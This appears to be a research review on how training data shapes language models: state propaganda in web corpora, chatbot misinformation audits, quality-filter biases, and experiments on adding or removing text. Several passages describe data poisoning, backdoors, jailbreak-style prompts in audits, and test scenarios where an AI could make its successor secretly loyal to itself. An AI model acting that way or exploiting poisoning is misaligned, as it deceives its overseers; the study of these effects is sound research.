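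| Study | What the team did | Result | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compared 189 million Chinese web pages with state-coordinated articles | 1.64% of pages matched | Direct observation |
| 2 | Had five commercial models finish phrases typical of those articles | Models completed 3% to almost 10% | Indirect sign of what the models trained on |
| 3 | Trained Llama 2 13B further on scripted news | Answers became more favourable to China's government | Causal, for this model and this kind of training |
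| 4 | Asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and English | Chinese answers were more favourable to China | Causal for the language of the question, not for state media |
| 5 | Repeated study 4 with real users' questions | Same pattern | Same as study 4 |
| 6 | Compared answers about 37 countries in the national language and in English | Answers in the national language were more favourable where the press was less free | Correlational |

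### State scripts in an open corpus

Study 1 used CulturaX, a cleaned and deduplicated corpus of 6.3 trillion tokens in 167 languages, derived from Common Crawl. The team compared its Chinese pages with about 530,000 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They counted a page as a match if enough of its five-word sequences also appeared in one of these articles. Two research assistants checked pairs just above the cut-off, and one saw copying in 86% of them and the other in 95%.

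By this measure, 3.1 million pages matched. Pages about football or the weather matched at roughly the overall rate of 1.64%, but pages that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions matched at rates between 3% and 24%. Matched pages outnumbered pages from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to 1. That ratio is probably too high, because deduplication may have deleted Wikipedia pages and kept copies from other sites. When Waight and colleagues searched for Wikipedia's text in the same way as the state's, the ratio was 12 to 1.

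Most of the matched pages share only some passages with an article, and few reprint a whole one. Many combine several unrelated items. The researchers think more of the matches come from official phrases spreading across the Chinese internet than from newspapers printing the scripts they receive. The ten websites with the most matches include a fiction site and the sites of a biotech company and a machine manufacturer.

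This makes the text hard to remove by blocking websites. Known government and news sites supplied only 12.2% of the matches, so a developer who blocked them all would still keep 88% of the matches. The developer would also lose 7.64% of all the Chinese pages, and only about one in 38 of those pages matched.

The contents of an open corpus do not prove what OpenAI or Anthropic trained on, so in study 2 the team gave those companies' models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated text. The models completed these phrases at least as often as common phrases from the rest of CulturaX. Although official language is formulaic, the state phrases were harder to guess, since only 6% of their openings had a single continuation in CulturaX, compared with 44% for the ordinary phrases. A model could still have learned a stock phrase from a company website, but the team also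 got models to reproduce some randomly chosen passages from scripted articles, which is better evidence that the articles themselves were in the training data.

### Adding the text to a model

Study 3 is the only one in which the researchers changed the training data. They chose Llama 2 13B because it had seen very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining in three separate runs:

- scripted news;
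- unscripted news from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted articles by topic, year and length;
- ordinary Chinese pages from CulturaX, without the pages that resembled state-coordinated text.

The researchers then fine-tuned each version on about 6,700 mostly English instructions so that it could answer questions. GPT-4o compared each version's answers with those of a version that had received only the fine-tuning. If the extra Chinese text made no difference, each version would win about half the comparisons.

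After training on 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time across 144 questions about China asked in Chinese. Training on unscripted news or ordinary pages also made answers more favourable, but by less. The team also asked versions trained on 64,000 examples from each collection whether China is an autocracy. The version trained on ordinary pages said yes. The one trained on unscripted news said no and described a hybrid system, and the one trained on scripted news called China a democratic country.

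The comparison with unscripted news is the best evidence that the state's own wording has an effect beyond that of Chinese text in general. The test is demanding because the unscripted articles also came from state-controlled media. However, the team matched topics only by broad categories such as local politics, so the scripted articles may have contained more praise of national leaders simply because they covered those leaders more. The ordinary pages are also subject to state influence because they come from a censored internet.

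It is hard to say how large the effect would be in normal training. In this run, the model was trained only on scripted news, after all its other training, which Waight and colleagues acknowledge probably increased the news's influence. CulturaX contains nearly 500 times as many matched pages as the 6,400 examples, but they are only 1.64% of its Chinese pages. The experiment may understate the effect in normal training if the effect depends on the number of documents, as it seems to for simple backdoors, but overstates it if the effect depends on their share of the text.

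Post-training could also weaken the effect. When the team translated the fine-tuning instructions into Chinese, the models' answers moved less. Developers of multilingual assistants usually post-train in several languages, so the English-only version of the experiment may exaggerate how much of the effect remains in a finished model. The main result still held when the team repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B.

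Training on scripted news also changed answers in other languages, most of all in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many tokens with simplified Chinese. English answers changed less. Ai2's English filter would remove most Chinese pages before training, so the scripted news should affect Olmo 3 much less than it affects multilingual open-weight models.

### The gap between Chinese and English answers

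If models learn the state's wording mainly from Chinese text, they should describe China more favourably in Chinese than in English. In study 4, nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers to the same question, one originally in Chinese and one in English. The team translated one answer in each pair so that the assistants couldn't tell which was which. The assistants judged the Chinese answer more favourable 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, for other questions.

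The team then used language models as judges to test more systems. The originally Chinese answer was more favourable to China in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. The figures were 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. In both families, the more capable model had the wider gap.

These results don't show why the Chinese answers were more favourable, since Chinese text might be more positive about China even without state scripts. Several models also described Russia and North Korea more favourably in Chinese. National pride alone wouldn't explain that, but Chinese writers may have warmer views of those countries too.

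Study 5 found the same gap with real user questions, including 822 from WildChat, the collection of chatbot conversations that Ai2 also used. About half of the Chinese political requests in a WildChat sample were for help with school essays or work documents, and only 30% were for information or opinions. A slanted answer may therefore reach people who never used the chatbot and don't know that it wrote what they are reading.

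Study 6 extended the comparison to 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their national language's speakers. China and Russia are not among them. The team asked each model about 134 questions per country, in the national language and in English, and compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index. Where the press was less free, answers in the national language were more favourable to the government than answers in English. Where the press was freest, the answers differed little or were less favourable in the national language.

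The pattern is unlikely to come from models being more positive about everything in some languages, because it did not appear when the team asked about the United States and China in the same languages. But countries with less press freedom also differ in many other ways, and 37 countries are too few to separate press control from these other differences. The comparison across countries does show that the Chinese result isn't unique to China.

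In a smaller test with vaccination schedules from more than 59 countries, the team found signs that public-health agencies also affect models' answers in the agencies' own languages. A developer's direct control can matter more than the web. DeepSeek-R1, whose Chinese developer must comply with censorship rules, gave answers more favourable to China than GPT-4o's on 99% of the questions, in English as well as Chinese.

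Most of the models in these studies are now old, but Waight and colleagues report that they found the same results when they repeated studies 2, 4 and 6 on the newest models available at publication. They warn that developers could close the language gap by translating questions behind the scenes, which would hide the influence without removing it.

Evidence from Russian-language models gives reason to doubt that the same pattern holds everywhere. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) compared four open models built on the same base model and further trained for different language communities. The researchers asked about ten disputed wartime claims in Ukrainian, Russian and English. When asked in Russian, the Ukrainian-oriented model resisted Russian disinformation least, and the Russian-oriented model rejected it most strongly. The researchers conclude that what the training text contains, which languages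 it covers and how the question is put matter more than the community a model is meant to serve. Perhaps the Ukrainian-oriented model's further training included so little Russian that its Russian answers still came mainly from the base model.

### The Pravda network in Common Crawl

Chinese state media write mainly for people, but the Pravda network, the large group of pro-Kremlin sites mentioned earlier, has so few readers that some researchers think it writes mainly for machines. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), a NewsGuard report, found that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet one of its English sites had only about 955 visitors a month. *Claude’s Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026) puts the count for 2025 at 6.3 million articles, on nearly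 300 active sites. The sites write almost nothing themselves and instead republish Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin commentators in dozens of languages.

The network's low readership is only indirect evidence that it is meant to influence AI. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, told Russian officials in January 2025 that spreading Russian narratives could change AI worldwide, but the French agency Viginum traces the network to TigerWeb, a company in occupied Crimea. The sites also use standard search engine optimization, which could help them reach either human readers or chatbots that search the web.

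DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's research group on online influence, checked how much of this material had entered Common Crawl. It found 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Those 40,000 pages are less than 0.002% of the 2.16 billion in a single monthly crawl. If they passed Ai2's filters at the same rate as the average crawled page, about 500 would reach the training mix. Deduplication might remove some of these, because the network republishes text that also appears elsewhere, but it would not remove translations.

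DFRLab then tested whether a model had learned from propaganda sites. It gave the base version of Llama 3.1 405B the opening sentence of a known article and let the model continue. The results varied by source:

| Source | In Common Crawl | Reproduced by the model? |
|---|---|---|
| An RT article from January 2023 about alleged US–Ukrainian biological laboratories | At least 17 copies in 2023 | Yes, almost word for word |
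| The main site of Doppelgänger, a Russian influence operation | Nearly 10,000 pages in 2023 | No |
| Sites of Glassbridge, a group of pro-China PR firms | Pages archived without their text | No |
| A Chinese state broadcaster's press release that circulated on such sites | Yes | Yes, almost word for word |
| The Pravda network | Nearly all archived after the model's data ended | Not testable |

The Glassbridge sites load their articles with a script, which Common Crawl's program doesn't run, so the archive stored those pages without the article text. Press releases on the same sites load without a script, so the archive holds their text. The Doppelgänger result suggests that many pages are not enough to make a model reproduce a text. But models memorise only a small part of their training data, so the result doesn't prove that Meta's filters kept the site out. The RT result shows that Llama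 trained on the article's text, possibly from another site that had copied it. It does not show that the model would repeat the claim if asked about biological laboratories.

DFRLab nevertheless concludes that "LLM training data has already been compromised" and that the Pravda pages will almost certainly skew future models. Its evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that a public archive contains propaganda and that at least one large model memorised some state-media text. Llama's training data ended in December 2023, before the network had a significant presence in the archive, so the audit found no effect of Pravda text on any model. Olmo 3 can't have learned much from the English site either, because Ai2's crawls end in 2024.

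The audit also cites the finding that 250 documents can compromise a model. Those documents all taught one rare trigger, whereas Pravda articles cover many subjects that other accounts in the training data also cover. Removing harmful content doesn't always require full retraining. Ordinary fine-tuning removed most of a planted brand preference, although some backdoors remained after it.

Propaganda can also enter training data indirectly, through pages that cite it. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), written with the Finnish company CheckFirst, documents links to Pravda sites in Wikipedia articles and in X's Community Notes, which users write to add context to posts. A Wikipedia sentence that relies on a Pravda article may enter a training corpus even if the article itself does not, and the filters that developers use to remove Pravda's own pages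 would miss the claim.

### Whether chatbots learn the claims or look them up

Chatbots' answers prompted most of the public concern about the network. NewsGuard's audit and *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, by Alyukov and colleagues, tested similar claims within weeks of each other and reported very different figures.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Published | March 2025 | October 2025, from tests in April |
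| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 false claims, each asked in three ways | 13 prompts |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated or supported a false claim | 33.6% | 5% |
| Linked to a Pravda site | 12% | 8% |

The two audits agree fairly well on how often chatbots linked to the network but differ on how often chatbots endorsed a false claim. Their methods could explain much of that difference. A third of NewsGuard's prompts imitated someone trying to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around a chatbot's safeguards. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated a false claim with only a warning to be cautious. Under its published rules, an answer that called the claim misinformation counted as a debunk, so the objection that NewsGuard mixed repeated claims with flagged ones applies only to answers with weaker warnings.

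The lower figure also has limits. It covers a narrow set of claims, because the 416 answers came from repeating 13 English prompts across four chatbots, two locations and four sessions. The rate also varied between products, and Gemini supported a false claim in 13.5% of its answers. Almost all of the 34 answers that linked to Pravda sites came from Microsoft's Copilot, and only four of the 34 used the links to support a false claim.

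Alyukov and colleagues attribute the links to data voids because they appeared almost entirely in answers to very specific prompts. Fourteen came from NewsGuard's prompts and 20 from prompts the team had matched to obscure Pravda stories. They argue that successful grooming would have produced links across all types of prompts. That doesn't follow, because flooding the web would also work best where nobody else has written anything. An invented event has no reliable coverage until a journalist or fact-checker debunks it, so whoever invents a story also creates a data void. They acknowledge that people can create data voids deliberately. Their evidence shows where chatbots are vulnerable but can't show whether anyone planned to exploit that vulnerability.

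It does support retrieval over training as the cause, as does NewsGuard's audit. NewsGuard reported that the network was targeting retrieved data. One chatbot answered a question about Ukrainian fighters burning an effigy of Donald Trump by citing a Pravda article of 20 February 2025. NewsGuard published the audit two weeks later, on 6 March, so the chatbot must have found the article on the web. Neither audit retested the same models with web search switched off, which would show how much they had learned in training. This test would be easy with open-weight models, which anyone can run without a search tool.

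Later audits have also tested chatbots with web access, and mostly found better results. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots two questions about each of 15 recent false claims from Russia, China and Iran. On average, the chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time. They failed less often than conventional search engines, whose first page of results sometimes contained only false accounts. The AI summaries above search results failed most often. All the questions were in English, and none imitated someone trying to produce propaganda, so the results are not directly comparable with NewsGuard's 33.6%.

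Results for a single chatbot can change, or appear to change, quickly between audits. Marchl and colleagues found that Claude repeated pro-Kremlin claims in 15% of answers to ordinary questions in April 2026, citing Russian state-affiliated sources each time. They called this a sharp increase in its reliance on such sources, up from 4% of answers in earlier audits. But the 15% is three answers out of 20, so one different answer would have changed it by five percentage points.

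Developers can fix retrieval faster than training data by refusing to cite a website, but this doesn't always work. The technology news site The Decoder reported that after Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites in March 2025, it began citing the network's posts on the Russian social platform VK. For *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained coders labeled 2,183 search results in nine languages according to whether they supported a recurring Russian propaganda narrative. A blocklist missed most of the pages that supported one, because mainstream sites that developers would not want to block also carried such content.

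Checking the text itself worked better but still produced many errors. The best language model that Tonneau and colleagues tested scored 0.73 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of pages supporting a narrative that it found with the share of its flags that were correct. Smaller models often flagged pages that discussed a narrative without supporting it. A developer who used one to clean a training corpus could delete fact-checks along with the propaganda.

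*TildeOpen LLM* reports a similar problem in pretraining. After blocking sanctioned websites, the developers still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in their Russian text. They sorted the documents into 200 groups by vocabulary and removed the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, about 5% of the Russian documents. This probably also removed independent Russian journalism on those subjects, so the model would know less about them from any source.

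### Publishers that keep crawlers out

Publishers are also withdrawing reliable text from the pool of training data. A website can use a file called robots.txt to list crawlers that may not fetch its pages. Compliance is voluntary, but the major AI crawlers generally respect these files. In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) compared the files of about 3,200 reputable news sites and 500 misinformation sites, classified using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. They found that 60.0% of the reputable sites completely barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. In September 2023, 23% of the reputable sites had done so.

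For open-weight models, the most important crawler is Common Crawl's. Between 40% and 50% of reputable sites barred it, compared with fewer than 5% of misinformation sites. This difference could raise the share of misinformation in a corpus. Suppose 100 news pages cover an event, 90 from reputable sites and 10 from misinformation sites. If the crawler is barred from 45% of the reputable pages and 5% of the others, 49.5 reputable pages and 9.5 misinformation pages remain on average, and misinformation rises from 10% of the coverage to 16%.

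The actual shift could be larger or smaller, because Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues measured the files, not the contents of any corpus. The sites that block crawlers may publish more than the rest, or less. Some sites also block crawlers directly, whatever their file says, though misinformation sites do this less often. The misinformation category includes conspiracy and pseudoscience sites, so the figures don't show how often state media in particular allow crawlers.

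DFRLab found that the robots.txt file and sitemap (a directory of pages for crawlers) on the Pravda network's English site make the whole site easy to collect. Whether a site admits or bars crawlers matters most for text about recent events. Crawls from before 2023 contain reputable reporting that its publishers would now withhold, but a developer who wants text about last month's events has to rely on the sites that still admit crawlers.

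The same restrictions can affect retrieval. Between 40% and 50% of reputable sites also barred ChatGPT-User, the program OpenAI uses to open pages during a conversation. A chatbot that respects the restriction may then find a false story but not the article that corrects it. NPR reports that Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when reliable sources are scarce. Wack and other researchers also found that fact-checks in a model's training data may greatly improve its answers about the claims they cover. Fact-checkers that block crawlers to protect their work therefore withhold some of the text most likely to improve those answers.

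## How developers' filtering and mixing choices steer a model

Developers discard most of the text that publishers let crawlers collect. Ai2 used a quality classifier to help decide what to keep for Olmo 3. Like most developers, Ai2 made these choices to raise benchmark scores, not to give the model particular views, but they still affect whose writing the model learns from. Some researchers have also changed training data specifically to alter a model's behaviour, and their experiments give a better idea of how much a developer can influence a model.

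### How a classifier learns what counts as good

A quality classifier learns to distinguish text the developer considers good from randomly sampled web pages, then scores every page by how closely it resembles the good text.

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the filter that OpenAI used for GPT-3, following its published description. Their good examples were 80 million words each from Wikipedia, books, and web pages that Reddit users had upvoted. They set these against 240 million words from Common Crawl and fitted a logistic regression. If x₁, x₂ and so on record the words and short phrases on a page, its score is

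P(good) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))).

Training sets the constant b and the weights w. A phrase that is more common in the good examples than in the web sample tends to get a positive weight, which raises the score of text containing it. The rebuilt filter classified about 92% of new text correctly. The formula doesn't measure whether text is true, so the people who pick the good examples decide what counts as quality.

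Classifiers trained on different examples produce different corpora. DCLM's classifier, like Ai2's, gives high scores to text that resembles a helpful explanation, while FineWeb-Edu's gives them to educational pages. *SmolLM2* (2025), a report on a family of small open models, compares a model trained on 350 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu with one trained on the same amount of DCLM. The FineWeb-Edu model did better on tests of academic knowledge, and the DCLM model on tests of everyday common sense. The developers chose a mix of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM.

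### Whose writing the filters remove

Gururangan and colleagues collected 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers to see whose writing the GPT-3 filter would keep. Articles from schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher, though each effect was small. The average score was one percentage point higher where local house prices were twice as high, the urban share of the population was 14 points higher, or the share of adults with degrees was 17 points higher.

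Together, the study's coefficients predict a score about 12 points higher for a school in a fully urban county where 60% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000 than for one in a fully rural county where 20% have degrees and a typical home costs $100,000. However, the school and neighbourhood characteristics explained only 14% of the variation between newspapers.

Subject matter had larger effects. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food, and those about sport 25 points higher. Factual reliability made no detectable difference when the team scored about 17,600 articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets. A filter like this would therefore not protect against state propaganda written in the style of a news agency.

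Word blocklists are a cruder filter. C4's developers built this older web corpus by deleting every page that contained any word on a list written for search-engine suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports that this removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. Only about 31% of a sample of the deleted pages fell into largely sexual categories, and others concerned medicine, law or politics.

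The dialect figures depend on a program that was trained on tweets to recognise dialects and works poorly on web pages. For *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), three native speakers checked pages from C4 that the program had labelled African American. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the pages where the program was 50% to 60% confident, but in only 23% of those where it was more than 90% confident. Many of the other pages were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The blocklist clearly removed many pages with this vocabulary, but the 42% figure may not describe Black Americans' own writing.

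The same program finds very little of the dialect in more recent corpora. It labels 0.03% of FineWeb's documents as African American, 0.02% of those in Olmo 2's pretraining mix and 0.01% of DCLM's. The figure is 0.0009% for FineWeb-Edu, which consists of the FineWeb pages that a classifier rated educational, so that filter seems to have cut the dialect's share about thirtyfold.

Deas and colleagues also tested 16 automatic filters on web pages in both dialects, and 13 gave lower scores to the pages in the African American dialect. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as an example of good writing. This is surprising because critics often blame Wikipedia-based filters for narrowing a corpus. Most of the filters scored transcripts of everyday speech higher than lyrics or tweets, but few such transcripts exist online. Deas and colleagues therefore think the choice of sources may matter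 more than the filters.

The direction of a bias can also depend on the type of filter. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven filters on English pages from an August 2024 crawl and looked at which people the removed text named. C4's blocklist removed 4.2% of the text naming Western women and 2.3% of the text naming Western men. A quality filter based on upvoted web pages removed 33% of the text naming Western women and 45% of the text naming Western men.

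Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filtering affects women most. This holds for most of the blocklists and toxicity filters they tested, but those removed less than 5% of the text. The two quality filters removed far more text, and more of it named men than women. If mentions fell in proportion to the text removed, the stricter quality filter would raise women's share of the people named from 21% to about 25%.

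Other languages and regions raise a similar problem. *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026), which adds region and topic labels to FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart, finds that the amount of text on cultural topics varies more than 100-fold between regions. That gap could come from the web or from the filters. The paper also finds no benchmark for 21% of the combinations of region and topic it examined. A developer who chooses a mix by its benchmark scores, as Ai2 did, would see no direct benefit from keeping text on those subjects.

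*Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reports that models trained on the best-scoring 10% of documents performed comparably whether the documents were selected with an adapted English classifier or a multilingual method. This suggests that adapting the classifier to other languages adds no bias, but any bias in the original classifier would remain.

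### Whether ordinary curation changes a model's politics

If filters change the style and subjects of a corpus this much, they might change its politics too. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025, revised September 2026) sampled six datasets from three families of open models and classified each English document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. It left out collections of code and mathematics.

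| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Pretraining Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Dolma 3 Mix | Pretraining Olmo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolma 3 Dolmino Mix | Midtraining Olmo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Dolci, fine-tuning examples | Post-training Olmo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.29 |
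| Dolci, preference pairs | Post-training Olmo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.47 |

Every dataset leans left, but classifier error makes the exact ratios of left-leaning to right-leaning documents uncertain. The team combined two language models to label the documents. On news articles with human labels, this method found 75% of the right-leaning articles but 59% of the left-leaning ones. Correcting for that difference alone would raise Dolma 3's ratio from 1.77 to about 2.25.

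Errors on neutral documents could shift the ratios in either direction. About 94% of Dolma 3's sample was neutral, so if the classifier mislabelled just 1% of those documents as political, they would make up about a sixth of everything it called political. But a separate check supports the finding of a left lean. When the team classified news articles by the known leaning of their publishers, articles from left-leaning publishers outnumbered those from right-leaning ones in Dolma 3, Dolmino and RefinedWeb.

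Ceron and colleagues then compared the views in the data with the views of the models. They asked each model whether it agreed with 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, varying the wording and repeating the questions until they had 2,160 answers per statement. They grouped the statements under eight policy issues, such as social welfare, migration and environmental protection, and averaged the answers on a scale from −1 to 1. For the training data, they scored each issue as

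(S − O) / (S + O),

where S is the number of documents that support the policy and O the number that oppose it. The average correlation between a model's scores and those of its training data was 0.88.

That average correlation is less conclusive than it seems. It covers seven pairings of a model with a dataset, five of them from stages of Olmo 3, and each correlation uses only eight points. The correlation for Pythia and the Pile was 0.66 and not statistically significant, partly because Pythia gave many invalid answers.

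The larger problem is that all six datasets lean the same way on all eight issues. The scores of the four datasets used before post-training correlate with one another at 0.96 on average. A model that supports social welfare and opposes limits on migration will therefore correlate strongly with almost any of them, including data it never saw. It would be better evidence if each model matched its own training data more closely than it matched other models' data. Pythia slightly favoured restricting migration even though the Pile, its training data, leaned against restriction.

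The developers of the Pile, RefinedWeb and Dolma 3 chose different sources and filters, but all three corpora lean in the same political direction. This is evidence against curators having a strong political influence. Their choices still mattered, since Dolma 3 differs significantly from the other two in the strength of its political lean on foreign policy and economic policy. It also has the lowest ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents of the three.

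These findings don't show how much Ai2's mixing procedure contributed. Raising the share of science pages should reduce the amount of political text, but it won't necessarily change the balance within that text. Ceron and colleagues sampled the finished mix, not the pool that Ai2 drew it from. Ai2 has published both the pool and the mix, so comparing them would measure the effect directly.

Olmo 3's post-training data contains less political text than its pretraining data, but that text is more one-sided. The fine-tuning examples lean more strongly than the pretraining corpora on five of the eight issues. But the model's views already leaned the same way before post-training, and their correlation with the data rose only from 0.91 to 0.96. The study can't show that changing the data would change the models' views, and apparently none of these developers was trying to change them this way.

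### Adding text to change behaviour

In the experiment with synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems, mentioned earlier, Tice and colleagues varied only the text about AI. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. Unlike a correlation between documents and answers, this design can show whether the text about AI caused a change in the models' answers.

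The test has 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering an AI system two actions. In one question, the AI designs its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or secretly to the AI's own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from articles, podcasts and textbooks on AI safety. For each of the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts, the team generated about 2,800 documents describing an AI that acts well in a similar situation, and about as many describing one that acts badly. They generated none for the 1,503 textbook questions, which test whether the effect carries over to new situations.

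The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. The post-trained models had received supervised fine-tuning and preference training on Ai2's data. For these results, the team tested them without a system prompt, which contains a developer's standing instructions to an assistant.

| Text about AI in the training data | Base model, questions with matching documents | Base model, textbook questions | Post-trained, questions with matching documents | Post-trained, textbook questions |
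|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 | 35 | 29 |
| Most text about AI removed | 31 | 22 | 31 | 25 |
| Good behaviour added throughout | 9 | 6 | 13 | 10 |
| Good behaviour added in midtraining only | 6 | 4 | 24 | 22 |
| Good behaviour added in a short final stage | 1 | 1 | 15 | 13 |
| Bad behaviour added throughout | 51 | 40 | 27 | 19 |
| Bad behaviour added in midtraining only | 67 | 60 | 45 | 38 |
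| Bad behaviour added in a short final stage | 74 | 68 | 46 | 39 |

Adding good examples had a much larger effect than removing text, and most of that effect remained after post-training. Filtering out text about AI removed 9.3% of the pretraining documents, yet after post-training the filtered model was only four points better than the unfiltered one.

Even the fall from 45% to 31% in the base models may overstate the benefit of filtering, because part of it may come from a weaker position bias. The team asked every question with the options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score 50%. The model trained on ordinary text had the strongest bias towards one position, which would have pulled its score towards 50%. Position bias can't explain scores as far from 50% as 9% or 67%.

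When Tice and colleagues added documents about misbehaving AI throughout training, misaligned choices rose from 45% to 51% on the questions with matching documents but did not change on the textbook questions. After post-training, however, this model behaved better than the ordinary one. The team suggests that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to correct in post-training, but does not have a full explanation.

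Such text can still be harmful. When the team added it only in midtraining, misaligned choices rose to 67%, the effect carried over to the textbook questions, and much of it remained after post-training.

### Midtraining as a point of leverage

The models that received the synthetic documents only in midtraining were trained on about 500 million tokens of them, compared with 5.5 billion for the models that received them throughout. In the base models, adding the documents only in midtraining had the larger effect. Most of the change appeared early in midtraining, so even less text might be enough.

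The advantage shrinks after post-training. Without a system prompt, adding good examples only in midtraining kept about half the benefit of adding them throughout. When the system prompt told the assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless, that share rose to about four-fifths. Late additions therefore give most of the benefit in a base model, but this is less certain for the assistant that people use.

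The short final stage kept about 90% of the benefit without a system prompt. It used one billion tokens, half of them synthetic, so its success could be due to the high share of synthetic text as well as its timing. It costs much less than training one of these models from scratch, which cost roughly $35,000.

A developer would need to choose the documents carefully, because general positive stories about AI had much less effect than documents about the dangerous situations in the test. The team tried adding about 880 million tokens of classic fiction rewritten to feature a kind AI, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a loyal AI companion. These stories may have contained too little about AI behaviour, or the models may have been too small to apply lessons from an adventure story to a question about their own successor.

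That result also suggests that the main experiment worked partly because the documents closely resembled the test. The textbook questions make simple memorisation unlikely, but they come from the same field and have the same format. The team found little difference between the models on tests of general personality traits. Adding good examples also did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples starts to behave badly in general.

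The improvement came with a modest drop in average scores on seven capability tests, from 49% to between 45% and 47%. Ai2's own 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, trained without these documents, made misaligned choices 15% of the time, close to the 13% for the best model that Tice and colleagues trained on unfiltered web text. More or better ordinary training may therefore produce much of the same effect on this test.

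### Removing knowledge

Filtering works better when the developer wants to keep knowledge out of a model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed biology text that could help someone make a weapon. Their models were the same size and had the same amounts of training as those of Tice and colleagues, who later started from one of the *Deep Ignorance* models.

The filter first flags documents that contain at least two words from a list of technical terms, which a language model drew up from about 24,000 scientific documents. A classifier then selects which of the flagged documents to remove. The stricter version skips the classifier and removes every flagged document, which was 8.4% of pretraining documents and 9.4% of midtraining documents. With the classifier, the midtraining figure would have been 5.0%, so nearly half of the flagged midtraining documents were probably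 harmless. The full two-step process used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on questions about related but harmless biology. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. They did somewhat better than chance in multiple-choice form, but that format is easy to exploit. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for random guessing. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge and common sense.

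The filtered models also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. That is more than ten times as much as models protected only in post-training could withstand. One of those post-training methods quickly stopped working even when the team fine-tuned the model on unrelated Wikipedia articles. Resistance to fine-tuning matters especially for open-weight models, because anyone can fine-tune a downloaded copy and the developer can't recall it.

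Filtering can't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models a scientific abstract containing the answer to a question, the models could answer it. Adding a post-training safeguard prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false biology documents, on the theory that a model with wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than one with none. Adding them did not clearly improve on filtering alone, and fine-tuning on them often raised the models' test scores. The researchers suspect that the documents did not form a consistent set of false beliefs, and that their vocabulary helped the models guess the answers. Slocum and colleagues had more success with false facts when they generated many varied documents about each one, so the quality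 of added text probably matters as much as its quantity.

### When curation matters

A broad filter selects for features that millions of pages share, such as length, formality or whether the text reads like an explanation. It can nearly eliminate a dialect without changing the political leaning of the remaining text, because people of all political views write both formally and informally. A developer who wanted to change a model's politics would probably have to filter by political content directly, as the makers of TildeOpen did when they removed Russian documents about war and geopolitics.

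Removing a subject from the training data works when a filter can recognise it and ignorance is an acceptable result. For example, a developer can accept a biology model that doesn't know a dangerous technique. But a model trained on little text about AI still has to answer when someone asks what an AI would do, and it will base the answer on whatever else it has learned. The developer then has to supply better examples of how an AI behaves.

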